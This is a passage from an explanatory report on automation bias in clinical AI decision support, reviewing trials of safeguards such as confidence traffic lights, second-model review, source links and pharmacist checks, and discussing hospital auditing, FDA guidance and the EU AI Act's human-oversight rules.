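Reviewers who judge a tool from the same notes it was given will tend to miss the same omissions. A physician reading the notes about the woman's headache would also see nothing missing, and would record a visit without errors. Abaluck and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier live studies, including Korom and colleagues', so they had a second clinician question the patient from the beginning.

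Supplying the missing symptoms from the on-site physician's records improved the model's feedback in Kano, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The rest of the gap may come from the model's judgment, from findings that a list of symptoms doesn't capture, or from differences in what the two professions usually prescribe.

### Rare injuries and incident reports

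Staff reports of harm can reveal injuries that a comparison of averages hides. Korom and colleagues write that Penda's patient safety reports contained no cases in which AI Consult's advice "actively caused harm". This is mildly reassuring about errors of commission but much weaker evidence about omissions, because a clinician who sees a green check mark and skips a test has received no harmful advice to report.

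There were 27 hospitalizations and six deaths in the randomized trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But it is hard to attribute an omission to the tool when nobody knows what the clinician would have done without it. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because it doesn't require tracing the cause of any particular death.

By that comparison, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. These are too few events to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ran from 70% lower with the tool to 94% higher, and the upper end would mean roughly three more deaths or hospitalizations for every 1,000 patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) said that the tool "was safe", and the paper's abstract uses the same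 word. However, Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion against treating the absence of a difference as proof that care with the tool is equally safe.

The researchers considered extending the trial at Penda's clinics to measure serious events directly, but decided this was impractical because simulations indicated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, so they see that many patients in about three months. The obstacles are following up all the patients and keeping a group of clinicians without the tool long enough for a comparison.

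## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well they work

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies compared care with and without a whole tool, so they can't show which of its features help clinicians catch its mistakes. Other researchers have tested single safeguards, such as a warning light beside the advice or a second model that reviews it. Training clinicians is not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour AI course, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14.0 points.

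Most of the tests measured a single overall score, so we have to infer whether a safeguard protects against wrong statements in the advice, steps missing from it, or both.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Physicians could check a model's answers more efficiently if they knew which ones to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi and colleagues tested a display meant to point physicians to those answers. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

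Physicians in the treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. They also saw a traffic light and a percentage rating for each recommendation, which was the average confidence of three language models in it. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if all three models have 100% confidence.

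Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true gain could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the loss that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial.

The published abstract doesn't separate the cases with faulty advice from those with sound advice, so the same average could reflect quite different effects. The signals may have raised scores by 15.2 points in the three cases with faulty advice and had no effect in the other three. Or they may have raised scores by 20 points in the faulty cases and lowered them by 4.8 points in the others by making physicians doubt good advice. The difference matters in ordinary use, where most advice is sound. If one recommendation in 20 were faulty, the signals would raise the average score by about 0.8 points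 in the first scenario and lower it by about 3.6 points in the second.

It's also unclear whether the general accuracy figure or the rating for the case produced the gain, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The general figure alone might have been enough to make physicians more careful, and it is much easier to provide.

The light can be orange whether or not the three models agree. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the models' confidence ratings are 98%, 97% and 96%, the average is 97% and the light is orange. If the ratings are 99%, 98% and 76%, the average is 91% and the light is still orange, although one rating is much lower than the others. Showing the three ratings separately would reveal that disagreement.

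### When all the models share a blind spot

The registration lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was to rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to approve them. It would matter more for GPT-5.1's own mistakes, since a model that generates a false claim will probably also approve it. The other two models might approve it as well if they were trained on similar texts. GPT-4, for example, approved GPT-3.5's mistaken advice to start HIV treatment early. The trial may therefore overstate how well the lights would work against a model's own errors.

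A simple calculation shows why shared mistakes matter so much. Let $s$ be the share of errors that none of the three models can recognize, and let $m$ be the chance that any one model misses one of the remaining errors. If the models miss those remaining errors independently, then

$$P(\text{all three miss an error}) = s + (1 - s)\,m^3$$

Suppose each of the three models misses 10% of errors. If they share no blind spot, $s$ is zero and all three miss the same error once in 1,000. If half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, $s$ is 5%, $m$ is about 5.3%, and all three miss about one error in 20. Adding a fourth or fifth model would hardly help, because the shared blind spot causes almost all of the errors that all three miss.

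A physician who sees an orange or green light beside such an error may be worse off than one who sees no light, because the light is another reason not to check. The green check mark in Penda's background checker poses the same danger.

This safeguard has difficulty catching a missing step, even when the rating models have the relevant knowledge. A model asked how confident it is in a recommendation may judge only what is written. If a plan names the right antifungal but omits the catheter, a rater could reasonably give it a high score unless its instructions also ask what the plan lacks. A red light also doesn't show what is missing. The physician might look up each item in the plan, find them all correct and dismiss the light as a false alarm. Qazi and colleagues' scoring included the next steps that physicians proposed, so omissions could affect the result, but the 7.6 points don't show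 by how much.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A physician who writes a plan before reading the model's can compare the two. The comparison could expose a wrong statement. It could also expose an omission, which few other safeguards could do, because the physician's plan may include the missing step.

Everett and colleagues tested whether it mattered if the physician or GPT-4 answered first, using 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, then show how its diagnoses compared with the physician's and give the evidence for and against each one. One group answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the chat and revised them after reading GPT-4's response. The other group read GPT-4's analysis before answering.

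| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who read GPT-4's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The gap between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant. But physicians who read GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient. This appears to count against requiring physicians to decide before seeing the model's analysis.

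It doesn't show that they were better at catching errors, though. GPT-4 had the highest average score, so deferring to it was a good strategy on these cases. The researchers planted no errors and didn't report separate results for the cases GPT-4 got wrong. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four, but Everett and colleagues acknowledge that a safety assessment would need to establish how often such drops occur and how much harm they could do.

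Physicians seem to defer more when they see the advice first. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians used an AI model to diagnose skin conditions. The physicians deferred especially strongly when they read a language model's explanation first. Columbia DBMI describes the work, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

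Physicians could defer more to the model and still get the higher scores that Everett and colleagues found, as counts from the CORA study illustrate. In that study, only the model was right in 171 decisions and only the physician was right in 48. If showing the advice first raised the adoption rate by ten percentage points and lowered the resistance rate by ten, physicians would gain about 17 right answers and lose about five. A hospital concerned only with average accuracy would show the advice first. One worried mainly about rare, severe errors in the advice might show it later, and would need to know how serious those five lost answers were.

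Answering first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added an average of 57 seconds per case, which was not a significant difference, or 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. A physician who consulted the model about 20 patients in a day would spend roughly 20 to 30 extra minutes. Many physicians would probably start skipping the step or writing a token answer.

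A second opinion can reveal an omitted step only if it contains something that the physician's plan doesn't. GPT-4 tended to repeat the physician's next steps as well as the diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. Its next steps completely overlapped with the physician's in 52% of the sampled cases when the physician answered first, compared with 24% when GPT-4 answered first. In 10% of second-opinion cases, GPT-4 also failed to display the required comparison, so some physicians didn't receive the whole safeguard.

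The trial could hardly have measured whether plans became more complete, because the instructions limited physicians to three next steps. GPT-4 listed seven, but a physician who noticed a fourth useful step in its answer could add it only by removing another.

### Explanations of the answer

If software displays the reasons for its advice, a clinician may recognize a bad reason and reject the advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in their 2023 chest X-ray experiment with a systematically biased model. Some clinicians saw highlights on the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The highlights could reveal that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did not significantly reduce the harm from its advice.

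Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which, unlike highlights, don't need interpreting. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, these explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, the largest changes of any type of explanation. If both figures are percentage points, such explanations would help on average only when the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Even then, they would make laypeople more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

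Primary care physicians did much better, and their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students were more likely than experienced physicians to defer to wrong advice. Xu, quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, concludes that the same explanation can "help an expert and mislead a beginner".

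This is more encouraging than the X-ray trial, but it's hard to say how far it applies to consultations. Primary care physicians see many skin conditions, whereas a generalist who asks about an unfamiliar cancer drug may know too little to find the flaw in an explanation, and could respond more like the students. Clinicians often use models for such questions. The physicians were also less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before judging the case themselves, so explanations and the timing of the answer need to be tested together.

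Explanations are a poor safeguard against missing steps because they usually justify only what the model recommended. A good explanation of why fluconazole suits a patient doesn't mention the catheter. A longer account of the model's reasoning might show that it ignored an important fact. Kenaston and colleagues found such faults in GPT-4's reasoning but did not test whether physicians would notice them.

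### Links back to the patient's record

Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone responded to inaccuracies in its AI-written hospital summaries by linking every fact to the original note. If a summary lists a blood clot that the patient never had, a physician who follows the link should find that the note doesn't mention one.

NYU Langone added the links after its pilot, so the pilot didn't test how well they work. Its planned next study won't isolate their effect either, because it will compare clinicians who have the summary tool with clinicians who don't, measuring the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them.

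A link to the patient's record is usually easier to check than a citation to a guideline. A reader can usually tell whether a note mentions a blood clot, whereas a cited passage can be relevant without settling the question, as in the CORA study. But the link can't show that the note is correct. If the record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, the link will lead to that entry and appear to confirm it.

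Physicians also have to follow the links. William Small, who led the pilot, told Becker's that it is "easy to just copy and paste". At ten seconds per fact, checking a summary with 30 facts would take five minutes, which could use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Source links seem well suited to the problem at NYU Langone, where senior physicians rated the AI-written drafts as more complete but less accurate than the physician-written ones, so wrong statements were the greater concern. However, a fact missing from the summary has no link. To find it, a reader would need to see which parts of the original record the summary didn't use. Since a summary has to leave out most of the record, software would have to select the few unused items that might matter.

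### A second model that revises the plan

A reviewer that edits the plan directly doesn't depend on a physician noticing a signal. Wu and colleagues tested this approach on NOHARM with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their tests, a model revised its own plan, another model revised it, or several models wrote plans independently and a final model combined them.

Teams of models did not always do better than a single model, and some combinations made the plans worse. The gain depended on a strong model as the final reviewer, as one would expect if the last model can delete good suggestions as well as bad ones. A hospital that added a cheap model to check an expensive one could therefore end up with worse advice.

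Using models from different developers also helped. Wu and colleagues compared teams with the same final reviewer and the same number of steps. Teams that included different models averaged 2.6 percentage points higher on F1, NOHARM's combined score, than teams in which one model reviewed its own work. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different developers make partly different mistakes. In the earlier formula, mixing developers reduces $s$, the share of errors that every model misses, but can't reduce it to zero.

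Most severe errors in single models' plans were omissions, so a reviewer that improves the overall score probably restores some missing steps, but the F1 result doesn't show how many. Language models also supplied the candidate actions for NOHARM's scoring lists, so a second model can raise the score by restoring steps that some models suggest, but the benchmark may not detect steps that all of them omit.

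A simpler way to reduce omissions is to ask for a complete answer. Wu and colleagues tried prompts that asked for thorough coverage within about 200 or 500 words. The prompts improved the scores of general models but lowered those of retrieval-based clinical systems. Wu and colleagues think this is because the clinical systems already have carefully written instructions. It would be risky for a hospital to copy a prompt that worked with one system into another without testing it.

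No physician took part in the tests of model teams. A more complete plan helps the patient only if the clinician carries it out, and physicians in the NOHARM randomized study left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. If a second model added an instruction to remove a catheter, the physician would see it but could still skip it.

### Pharmacists with a language model

Pharmacists already act as second reviewers for many hospital treatment plans by checking prescriptions before patients receive the drugs. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes an experiment that compared pharmacists alone, a language model alone, and pharmacists helped by the model. The researchers wrote 40 patient cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors, and tested five models, all of which could search medical sources.

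Pharmacists working with the model were the most accurate, at 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. An improvement from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both 1.5-fold, but the first leaves most of the dangerous errors in place.

The other results suggest that many errors remained. Recall was 0.61, so the pharmacists and the model together found about 56 of the 91 errors and missed about 35. Precision was 0.57, which implies about 42 false alarms, or one per case, if the researchers counted it the same way.

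False alarms would be a larger problem on a real ward, because the study's cases averaged more than two errors each and most real charts probably contain fewer. If one chart in ten had a single error, and the pharmacist and model still raised about one false alarm per chart, then at the same recall they would find about six real errors in every 100 charts and raise about 105 false alarms. About one alarm in 18 would be real, and a pharmacist who had to telephone a physician about each one would soon start ignoring them. The pharmacists also knew when they had the model's help, which may have affected how carefully they worked.

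The pharmacist's review comes later than the other safeguards, after the physician has accepted the advice, so it can catch an error whatever its source. It probably works best against wrong drugs and doses, because the pharmacist has a prescription to check. A pharmacist who reads the chart can also notice that a patient needs a drug nobody has ordered. The study combined different kinds of prescribing error in one accuracy figure, so it doesn't show whether the model helped pharmacists notice missing drugs. A forgotten blood test or catheter may fall outside a medication review.

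### Which errors each safeguard leaves uncovered

None of these tests measured whether a clinician noticed that a needed step was missing from a model's advice. The evidence on wrong statements is better, though still limited:

| Safeguard | Wrong statement in the advice | Step missing from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating and traffic light | Probably helps, unless the rating models share the mistake | The light doesn't identify the step, and there is no separate result |
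| Answering first | Physicians defer less to the AI | The physician's own plan may contain the step, but no test has measured this |
| Explanation | No significant protection in the X-ray trial; experienced physicians resisted wrong explanations of skin conditions | An explanation usually covers only what the model recommended |
| Link to the original note | Should expose invented facts, but there is no test yet | A missing fact has no link |
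| Second model | Can improve the plan if the final reviewer is strong | Probably restores some steps, but not those that all the models miss |
| Pharmacist with a model | Finds more serious prescribing errors | No separate result, and tests or procedures may be outside the review |

Penda's background checker comes closest to a positive result on omissions. Clinicians who used it left out fewer history details, tests and follow-up plans. But the checker found gaps in what clinicians had written themselves. If a clinician had copied an incomplete plan from a chatbot, a checker built on a similar model might have missed the same gap and displayed a green check mark.

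Until researchers report errors of commission and omission separately, a better overall score is weak evidence that a safeguard reduces errors of omission. In Skitka's simulator, explaining automation bias to students reduced only their errors of commission, but a combined total would have suggested that it partly reduced both kinds.

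## How to design an assistant that guards against both errors

No safeguard tested so far clearly reduces both kinds of error, so a hospital has to combine several, and the best combination depends on the task. For the allergy, the catheter and the early HIV treatment, it probably makes sense to have ordinary software handle the steps that someone can list in advance and leave the rest to the language model. Researchers have tested some parts of the three designs that follow, and the rest is inferred from how the errors arise.

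### Prescribing: check the allergy record first

Suppose a physician asks which antibiotic to give a patient with pneumonia. Before the model proposes a drug, ordinary software reads the coded allergy field in the patient's record and applies a fixed rule. The field needs separate values for "allergy," "no allergies" and "not asked," because a blank could mean either of the last two.

| Allergy record | What the software does |
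|---|---|
| No allergy | Tells the model so, and shows the physician who asked the patient and when |
| Allergy recorded | Flags related drugs and shows what the reaction was, or asks if the record doesn't say |
| Not known | Displays a question about allergies before the model names a drug |

Unlike a language model, a fixed rule gives the same result every time, and a hospital can test it on every drug it stocks.

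The model can still help by searching free text. If an old letter mentions that penicillin made the patient's throat swell, the model can show that sentence to the physician. But it shouldn't be able to change the allergy field to "no allergy", because the generated notes that Asgari and colleagues studied sometimes contradicted what the patient had said.

When an unconscious patient has a severe infection, treatment can't wait for an answer about allergies. The physician should be able to mark the answer as unavailable and continue. The assistant would leave the field at "not known" and ask again when the patient wakes up or a relative arrives. A recorded allergy also shouldn't block every related drug, since many of these labels are mistaken. Showing the reaction lets the physician distinguish nausea from anaphylaxis.

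Only the alert in this design has been tested. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, correct alerts prevented most of the missed errors. The three values and the question are inferred. The closest evidence for them comes from Asgari and colleagues, who reduced major omissions in generated notes with a prompt that, among other instructions, told GPT-4 to always state whether the patient had drug allergies.

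### Catheters: list every device and ask about each one

A physician who asks a chatbot about an antifungal drug may not mention the patient's catheter. The software therefore needs its own list of the devices in each patient, with the date and purpose of each. Nurses could confirm the list once a day, and the software could prompt the team during the ward round to check whether the patient still needs each device.

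Hospitals already use two tools of this kind. A reminder prompts staff to consider whether a catheter is still needed. With an automatic stop order, permission to keep the catheter expires on a set date unless a clinician renews it. Studies, mostly of urinary catheters, have generally found that these tools get catheters out sooner and reduce infections. Many studies compared a ward before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time may explain part of the benefit. Removing a central venous catheter by default is riskier than removing a urinary one, because the patient may be receiving essential drugs through it, so an expired order should leave the catheter in place and refer the decision to a physician.

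This evidence concerns routine removal to prevent infection. It doesn't show that removing a catheter helps once *Candida* is in the blood, which is the point Nucci and colleagues disputed.

A positive blood culture should therefore trigger a separate prompt. When the laboratory reports yeast, the software could attach the device list to the result and to any question the physician asks the model about treatment. The physician would then choose either to remove the catheter or to give a reason for keeping it. This design is an inference, but it suits both sides of the dispute because the physician has to make a decision and is free to choose either option.

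The list could also create a new error of omission. If a patient arrives from another hospital with an implanted port and nobody enters it, the list will seem complete and the physician may stop checking for other devices. The prompt should therefore show when a nurse last confirmed the list and include a question about whether the patient has any device that isn't on it.

### Starting a treatment: require the timing and show the source

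GPT-3.5 recommended the right kind of treatment for HIV but at a dangerous time. Missing timing is easier to notice as an empty field on a form than as an omission in prose. For each new treatment, the assistant would have to fill in a form with the condition the advice applies to, when to start, any contraindications (reasons not to start) and the passage that supports each entry.

For the patient with cryptococcal meningitis, the condition field would prompt a question about previous HIV treatment. The timing field would read "four to six weeks after antifungal treatment begins". If the antifungal drugs started on March 1, ordinary software could calculate the window as March 29 to April 12 and display a warning if someone ordered HIV drugs on March 10.

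The software should copy the source passage directly from a stored guideline, because a model may misreport it, as GPT-4 did with a WHO guideline. A physician who saw the original passage could have noticed that GPT-4 contradicted it.

A copied passage may not answer the question, and the CORA study suggests that physicians can mistake a relevant passage for proof. Placing each field beside the exact words that support it might help. If a passage recommends HIV treatment but doesn't mention timing, the timing field would have no text beside it. Chanda and colleagues didn't test this kind of display, so this suggestion is also an inference.

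A model that has to complete every field may invent an entry, so the form must accept "Not found in the source" as an answer. The form also describes only the treatments that the model proposes, so it wouldn't show that the plan omits draining spinal fluid. For well-understood conditions, specialists could write a short checklist of steps that every plan must address, and the software could show which ones the plan leaves out.

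### The cost of warning too often

All these designs add questions and warnings, and clinicians stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when unsafe orders are rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 orders are unsafe, and that the checker flags 90% of the unsafe orders (its sensitivity) and gives no warning for 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

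| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe order | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe order | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{180}{180 + 490} \approx 27\%$$

Prescribers override most allergy alerts in ordinary practice, and in this example even a prescriber who judged every warning correctly would override 73% of them. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks how many of the overridden warnings were right. Agweyu and colleagues' panel did this in Kenya by judging both the alerts and the officers' responses.

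Making the checker more sensitive to catch the 20 missed orders could leave patients less safe. Suppose sensitivity rises to 99% but specificity falls to 85%. The checker would now flag 198 unsafe orders and 1,470 safe ones, so only 12% of its warnings would be right. If prescribers acted on 80% of correct warnings before the change and 60% after it, they would stop about 119 unsafe orders instead of 144.

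Better information can reduce false alarms without this loss. If the recorded "allergy" was nausea, the software can show a note instead of a pop-up. In the original example, raising specificity from 95% to 99% at the same sensitivity would reduce false alarms from 490 to 98, and about 65% of warnings would be right. Timing probably matters too. Asking a physician about a catheter during the ward round interrupts less than asking while they are writing another patient's prescription.

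### Monitoring after launch

Clinicians may check an assistant carefully in its first week and much less after months of good answers. The developer may also replace the underlying model. A hospital therefore needs to keep measuring errors after launch.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit that compares clinicians and a model on the hospital's own cases. Clinicians write a diagnosis and plan without help, the model receives the same information, and reviewers score both. The audit starts before launch, and the hospital repeats it on samples from practice. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

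| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% of 7.5%). The actual figure is 2.1 times as high, so they tend to fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could refuse a tool if this ratio exceeds a limit set in advance, such as 1.2.

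That limit could lead a hospital to reject a good tool. In the example, the model is still right in 84% of the cases that clinicians get wrong. If a better model were wrong in only 2% of cases, and clinicians were also wrong in half of those, both would be wrong in 1% of cases, about five times the 0.19% expected by chance. The better model would fail the test by a wider margin, even though it makes fewer errors and shares fewer with clinicians. The test also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

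The four counts are more useful than the ratio, particularly if the hospital repeats them. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases that clinicians also miss. Their proposal, which they call conceptual, would give named people the power to pause the tool and require a new audit after any major change to the model. The hospital would need contractual access to the logs.

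Reviewers should also count omissions and commissions in the advice separately and weight them by severity. Suppose an update reduces severe omissions in a monthly sample from six to three but increases severe commissions from one to three. With NOHARM's weight of 24 for a severe error, the weighted total for omissions falls from 144 to 72, while the total for commissions triples from 24 to 72. Reviewers who saw only the combined total, which falls from 168 to 144, would see an improvement and miss the rise in commissions. Whether the update is better overall depends on which patients each kind of error affects.

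The errors a checker misses are among the cases where it gave no warning. In the example of 10,000 orders, 9,330 produced no warning and 20 of those were unsafe, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one unsafe order. Reviewers could find more by checking cases where failure is likely, such as penicillin orders for patients whose allergy status is unknown, or yeast in the blood of a patient with no catheter on the device list. If such cases made up 5% of the orders without a warning and contained half of the missed errors, reviewers would find ten errors by checking all 470 or so.

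Reviewers still need a smaller random sample of cases, because they can target only the failures they foresee. In some of these cases, a second clinician should also speak to the patient. Otherwise the reviewers will miss whatever the first clinician left out of the record, as the study in Kano showed.

Simulations can show whether clinicians are still checking the advice. Audits can't, since a low error count may just mean that the model made few mistakes that month. Every few months, staff could review plans for fictional patients, some with a harmful step added and some with a needed step removed. If the share of removed steps they noticed fell from 60% to 40%, they would be checking less well, even if the audits found few errors. The planted errors should never go into real patients' records, where an unnoticed one could injure someone.

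Clinicians should do some of these exercises without the assistant. AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on automation gradually lose the ability to do a task alone. They would then be less able to notice what a plan lacks.

### What the FDA says about automation bias

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of the four criteria for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance, which it revised in January 2026.

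In both the 2022 and the 2026 versions, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, in the human-factors sense of both terms. Other parts of the guidance changed:

| | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third criterion, on supporting a clinician's judgment | Discussed under the fourth criterion, on independent review |
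| A single recommendation | Regulated as a device, because users may accept one answer more readily than a list | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Regulated as a device | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for some of them |
| Urgent decisions | Regulated as a device | Still regulated as a device |

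The FDA said in 2022 that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer than on software that gives a list of options. This is plausible for errors of commission, because a list at least shows that there are alternatives. It is less convincing for errors of omission, because a list of five antifungal drugs doesn't remind a clinician to consider removing an infected catheter.

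The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aerospace paper. The criticism of the citation is fair, but much newer studies of prescribing and diagnosis have found the same bias. The evidence is weaker for the FDA's claim that urgency increases the bias. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists, a countdown made wrong changes larger but not more frequent.

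Several of the FDA's recommendations fit the three designs. The agency wants software to show when expected information is missing, give the date or version of the guideline it used, and avoid overloading the clinician with detail. It also lists drug-allergy warnings among the functions that can qualify for the exemption.

One of the FDA's examples is less reassuring. It describes software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalizations and previous antibiotics, but doesn't list allergies among the inputs. The FDA says elsewhere that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", so the example probably isn't permission to ignore allergies.

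An assistant that writes whole treatment plans could be hard to classify. A physician has weeks to decide when to start HIV treatment after meningitis, but may have to relieve dangerous pressure in the skull the same day. If the software covers both decisions, the urgent one could bring it under device regulation. The FDA also recommends that developers specify the required inputs, which is difficult for a chatbot that accepts whatever the physician types.

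### The European rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI clinical decision support will count as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. A general chatbot may fall outside this category if its developer doesn't offer it for medical purposes, even when physicians use it every day.

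These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, is December 2, 2027. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee also supports removing duplicate requirements, but wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

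### Who is liable

Schwartz and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a physician's liability for following AI advice depends on the standard of care, roughly what a competent physician would do in the same situation. If that is the test, it probably covers omissions too. A competent physician asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, so it would be a weak defense that the model's advice didn't include them.

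A physician who rejects the model's advice and gives standard care would be in a safer position, even if the advice turns out to be right. This gives physicians a reason to check unusual recommendations, but also to ignore good ones that go beyond common practice. That could change if using an AI assistant became part of standard care, because a physician might then have to justify ignoring it.

A lawyer can find a red alert that a physician dismissed in the logs much more easily than a warning that never appeared. Physicians who know this may follow doubtful alerts to protect themselves, much like the endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon and colleagues' example. Recording a brief reason for each override could protect physicians who had good grounds, but it would also make overriding more work.

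Developers and hospitals may also be liable, depending on the country and on what went wrong. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move more of the burden to them. A practical argument for this is that a hospital can count omissions across thousands of cases and a developer can change the software, while a physician sees only the plan for one patient.

### Whether a right to review is a working check

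Article 14 gives people the power to override a system, and the FDA's exemption applies only if they can review its reasoning. Neither rule shows that they will notice a mistake. Amoei and colleagues observe that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it works. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

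Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, particularly against errors of omission. Explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's simulator didn't reduce their omissions, and training in AI didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law unevenly divides responsibility for reducing the bias between developers and the organizations that use their systems.

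Letting clinicians override the assistant doesn't help with omissions either, because when it leaves out a step, they have no advice to reject. Clinicians also need time to review the advice properly. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because clinicians probably wouldn't have that time, but it doesn't account for their workload. A physician with ten minutes per patient may have no more time to review a routine plan than an urgent one.

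A hospital can test whether review works by planting errors in plans and measuring how many its staff catch while working at their normal speed. Suppose physicians notice 70% of the harmful steps added to a plan but only 25% of the needed steps removed from it. Their review would be a useful check on errors of commission but a poor one on errors of omission. The hospital would then do better to work on the allergy question and the device list than to remind physicians again to read the model's advice carefully.
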